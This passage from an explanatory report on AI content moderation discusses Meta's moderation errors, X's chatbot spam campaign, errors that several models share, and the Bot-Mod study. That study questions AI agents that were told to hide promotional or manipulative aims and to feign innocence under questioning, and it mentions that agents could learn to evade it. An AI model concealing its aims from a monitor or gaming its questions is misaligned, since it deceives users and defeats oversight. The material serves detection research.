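*Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) summarises a harsher account that Meta staff gave the Guardian in November. They described "skeleton teams" and said the AI often removed acceptable posts because it misunderstood nuance, particularly in languages other than English. One employee tried to contact colleagues about a problem and found that their teams no longer existed. Another said it had become much harder for users to get a wrong decision corrected, even if they knew someone at the company. Meta rejected the criticism, repeated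 the 13% and 10% figures and pointed out that users can appeal.

Both accounts could be true, because Meta's figures are averages. Suppose human reviewers make 900,000 decisions in widely spoken languages and 100,000 in smaller ones, and get 5% wrong in each group, for a total of 50,000 mistakes. If AI makes 13% fewer, the total falls to 43,500. But mistakes in the smaller languages could double from 5,000 to 10,000 while those in the larger ones fell from 45,000 to 33,500. Employees who handled complaints in the smaller languages would see moderation get much worse.

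The total number of mistakes can also rise if the AI makes more decisions than people did. If it makes 13% fewer mistakes per decision but 15% more decisions, the total stays about the same.

The staff accounts have weaknesses too. The sources are anonymous, people with complaints are more likely to talk to a journalist, and nobody gave an error rate. But the accounts describe a problem that Meta's tests don't address. If the teams that corrected mistakes have shrunk, each mistake may do more harm even if there are fewer of them. Error rates by language and the average time to correct a wrong removal would help settle the dispute more than another overall average.

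The language figures matter because, according to APC's *Meta’s AI ambitions and platform integrity in South Asia*, online abuse in the Global South has sometimes led quickly to persecution offline, and earlier moderation failures at Meta contributed to this.

### Questioning an agent about its intentions

A post can follow every rule and still serve a hidden purpose. For example, an AI agent might recommend a digital wallet in a helpful tone because its operator profits from the wallet. *Moderation by Interrogation* (Al-Lawati, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces Bot-Mod, a system that questions the agent.

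Bot-Mod works in four steps and considers five possible intentions: ordinary participation, hidden promotion, pushing a political or ideological agenda, tricking others into revealing information or taking actions, and spam.

1. A language model reads the post and gives each intention a starting probability.
2. Bot-Mod asks the agent a question. One type asks how it chose where to post, another asks for links that a moderator can check, and a third confidently claims that the agent is serving an outside goal and invites it to disagree.
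3. The model calculates how likely the agent's exact words would be if it were pursuing each intention, and Bot-Mod adjusts the probabilities.
4. It stops when it is at least 98% sure whether the agent is harmless, or after three questions. It flags the agent if the harmful intentions add up to at least 50%.

In the third step, the model measures how well each intention predicts the words of the answer, compared with typical answers to the same question. This doesn't depend on whether the answer sounds innocent. Bot-Mod then multiplies each intention's probability by e^(15.4 × d), where d is the average log advantage per word fragment, and rescales the probabilities to add up to one.

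Suppose there is a 70% chance, based on the post, of ordinary participation and a 30% chance of hidden promotion. If the hidden-promotion hypothesis predicts the first answer better by 0.1, the odds of hidden promotion rise by a factor of about 4.7, and its probability goes from 30% to 67%. Two more answers like that would raise it to 90% and then nearly 98%.

The researchers tested Bot-Mod on artificial data modelled on Moltbook. They wrote hidden instructions for agents in seven of its communities, had three small language models follow them, and told the harmful agents to conceal their aims. Bot-Mod caught 67% of the harmful items and wrongly flagged 9% of the harmless ones. Its F1 score for separating the two was 0.75, compared with 0.66 for a version that only read the post. In communities it had not been tuned for, the improvement was smaller, from 0.66 to 0.70.

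Questions helped most with short comments, which reveal little alone. When the researchers told harmful agents to act innocent if a moderator questioned them, Bot-Mod caught slightly more of them than before, probably because a sudden claim of innocence doesn't resemble an ordinary member's answer. A language model used only to classify the same conversations caught 11 to 13 percentage points fewer harmful agents than Bot-Mod.

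The false positives would be a serious problem on most sites. More than two-fifths of the test items were harmful, but if only 100 of 10,000 posts were, Bot-Mod would catch 67 of them and wrongly flag about 900 others, so 93% of its flags would be wrong. It could help a moderator decide whom to investigate, but it shouldn't ban anyone by itself.

It also takes a lot of computing power. Each item needs nearly three questions and about 18 calls to the moderating model. At Moltbook's early-March average of 17,616 posts a day, that would be about 320,000 calls a day, without counting comments. Stopping at 90% certainty instead of 98% would reduce the computation by about a third without making the basic judgement of harmful or harmless any worse. Even so, an attacker could waste a lot of the site's computing power with posts that take little effort to produce. Moderators would do better to question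 an account once, and only when something else about it looks suspicious.

A model can at least hold these conversations without tiring, unlike the Wikipedia editors who dealt with TomWikiAssist's replies. But the agents in the test were small models following short instructions. A stronger agent that had practised against Bot-Mod's twelve published questions might well do better.

### Spammers who change their methods

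Tests on a fixed set of posts don't measure how well AI moderates when people learn to evade it. In July 2026 X, formerly Twitter, announced that it had removed 42,000 accounts that used chatbots to reply to people automatically. Search Engine Journal's *X Live-Tweets Its Fight Against Chatbot Spam In Real-Time* collects the updates that X's head of product, Nikita Bier, posted on the campaign for about a day. Most of the accounts had posted generic commentary about AI to gain followers and then sell promotion to AI companies.

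Bier described one spammer who had changed methods 40 times in six months, or about every four and a half days, each time after X blocked the previous method. He said X now responded within 12 to 18 hours, whereas Twitter would have left such a problem for months. If each new method worked for 12 to 18 hours, the spammer could post for only about 11% to 16% of the six months. The spammer evidently still found spamming worthwhile, but X had made it much less productive.

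Some spammers used Grok, X's own chatbot, to write their replies until X blocked that method too. Moderators can't assume an account is legitimate just because it uses a reputable company's model.

Fast responses leave less time to test a new filter on innocent accounts. During the campaign, one user received a notice that their account was spam, asked for a review and got the account back about 12 hours later. In May, PiunikaWeb (2026) had reported that long-standing users were complaining after X told them their posts looked automated. Neither report includes the number of accounts X wrongly restricted. If 1% of the 42,000 removals were mistakes, X wrongly removed 420 accounts.

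X's figures come from the company, and Bier had reason to present the campaign as a success. The 40 changes of method are more convincing evidence because they show how often the earlier defences failed. A language model that compares text with a policy would have done little against Digg's false votes.

### Mistakes that models share

A site might use a second model to check the first one's flags. In the example with 19,400 flags, suppose the second model is equally accurate and its mistakes are unrelated to the first one's. It would confirm 9,025 of the 9,500 correct flags and only 99 of the 9,900 wrong ones. About 99% of the remaining flags would be right, and hardly anyone would need to check them.

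In practice, different moderators often make mistakes on the same posts, because some posts are hard for everyone. Among 1,000 posts that Bluesky had labelled as violations, Majumdar and colleagues judged 163 to be acceptable. Their published figures imply that each of the four language models also flagged about 110 to 123 of these, or roughly two-thirds to three-quarters. The same models wrongly flagged less than 4% of acceptable posts in the random sample.

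If the second model repeated two-thirds of the first one's wrong flags, it would confirm 6,600 of them instead of 99. Only 58% of the remaining flags would be right, compared with the original 49%.

The overlap doesn't prove that the models copied a flaw from one another. Bluesky's labels came partly from different software and partly from people, so the posts were probably borderline, and the researchers may have misjudged some of them. Whatever the reason, a second model helps least in these cases. Similarly, an author who appeals to the model that removed the post, with no new information, will probably get the same answer.

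Shared mistakes can also get into the tests. Dong and colleagues used three language models to label their benchmark and called in a person only when all three disagreed, so a mistake made by two of them was recorded as the correct answer. One of the three, Claude Sonnet 4, also scored among the best on the benchmark, perhaps partly because it had helped to write the answers.

Relying on one model also makes it easier for spammers to exploit a mistake. Suppose human moderators each miss a certain scam 20% of the time, more or less at random. A spammer who posts it 100 times gets about 20 copies through. A model that misjudges the wording may let through all 100, and the same wording will work on every other site that uses that model with similar rules.

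### What should people still check?

In the example, the ten moderators have 80 hours a day between them, but checking every flag would take 162. Most models can give each flag a rough confidence score, which helps to divide the work. Suppose 10,000 of the 19,400 flags have high scores and 90% of those are real violations. The other 9,400 then contain only 500 violations.

If the model removes high-scoring posts and people check the rest, wrongful removals fall from 9,900 a day to 1,000. This takes 78 hours, nearly all the time the moderators have. They could also leave low-scoring posts up unchecked. The site would then miss 1,000 violations a day instead of 500, but the moderators would have almost all their time for appeals and other work. This is probably the better choice for ordinary spam, but it isn't for threats of violence, so it makes sense to set the cut-off separately for each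 kind of violation.

The consequences of a mistake matter as much as the model's confidence. Moderators can restore a hidden comment within minutes, but a member who loses a ten-year-old account may not come back, and a false report to the police can do lasting harm. A person should decide whether to ban an account or contact the police, even when the model is very confident.

If moderators check 200 random removals a day, which takes 100 minutes, they can estimate the share of mistakes to within about seven percentage points. They should draw separate samples for smaller languages and for newly changed rules, because the models are most likely to make mistakes there, and an overall average would hide them.

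Missed violations are much harder to find, since only 500 of the 980,600 unflagged actions in the example break the rules. Moderators would have to check nearly 20,000 at random to find ten, so they should sample mostly from posts with many views or with scores just below the cut-off.
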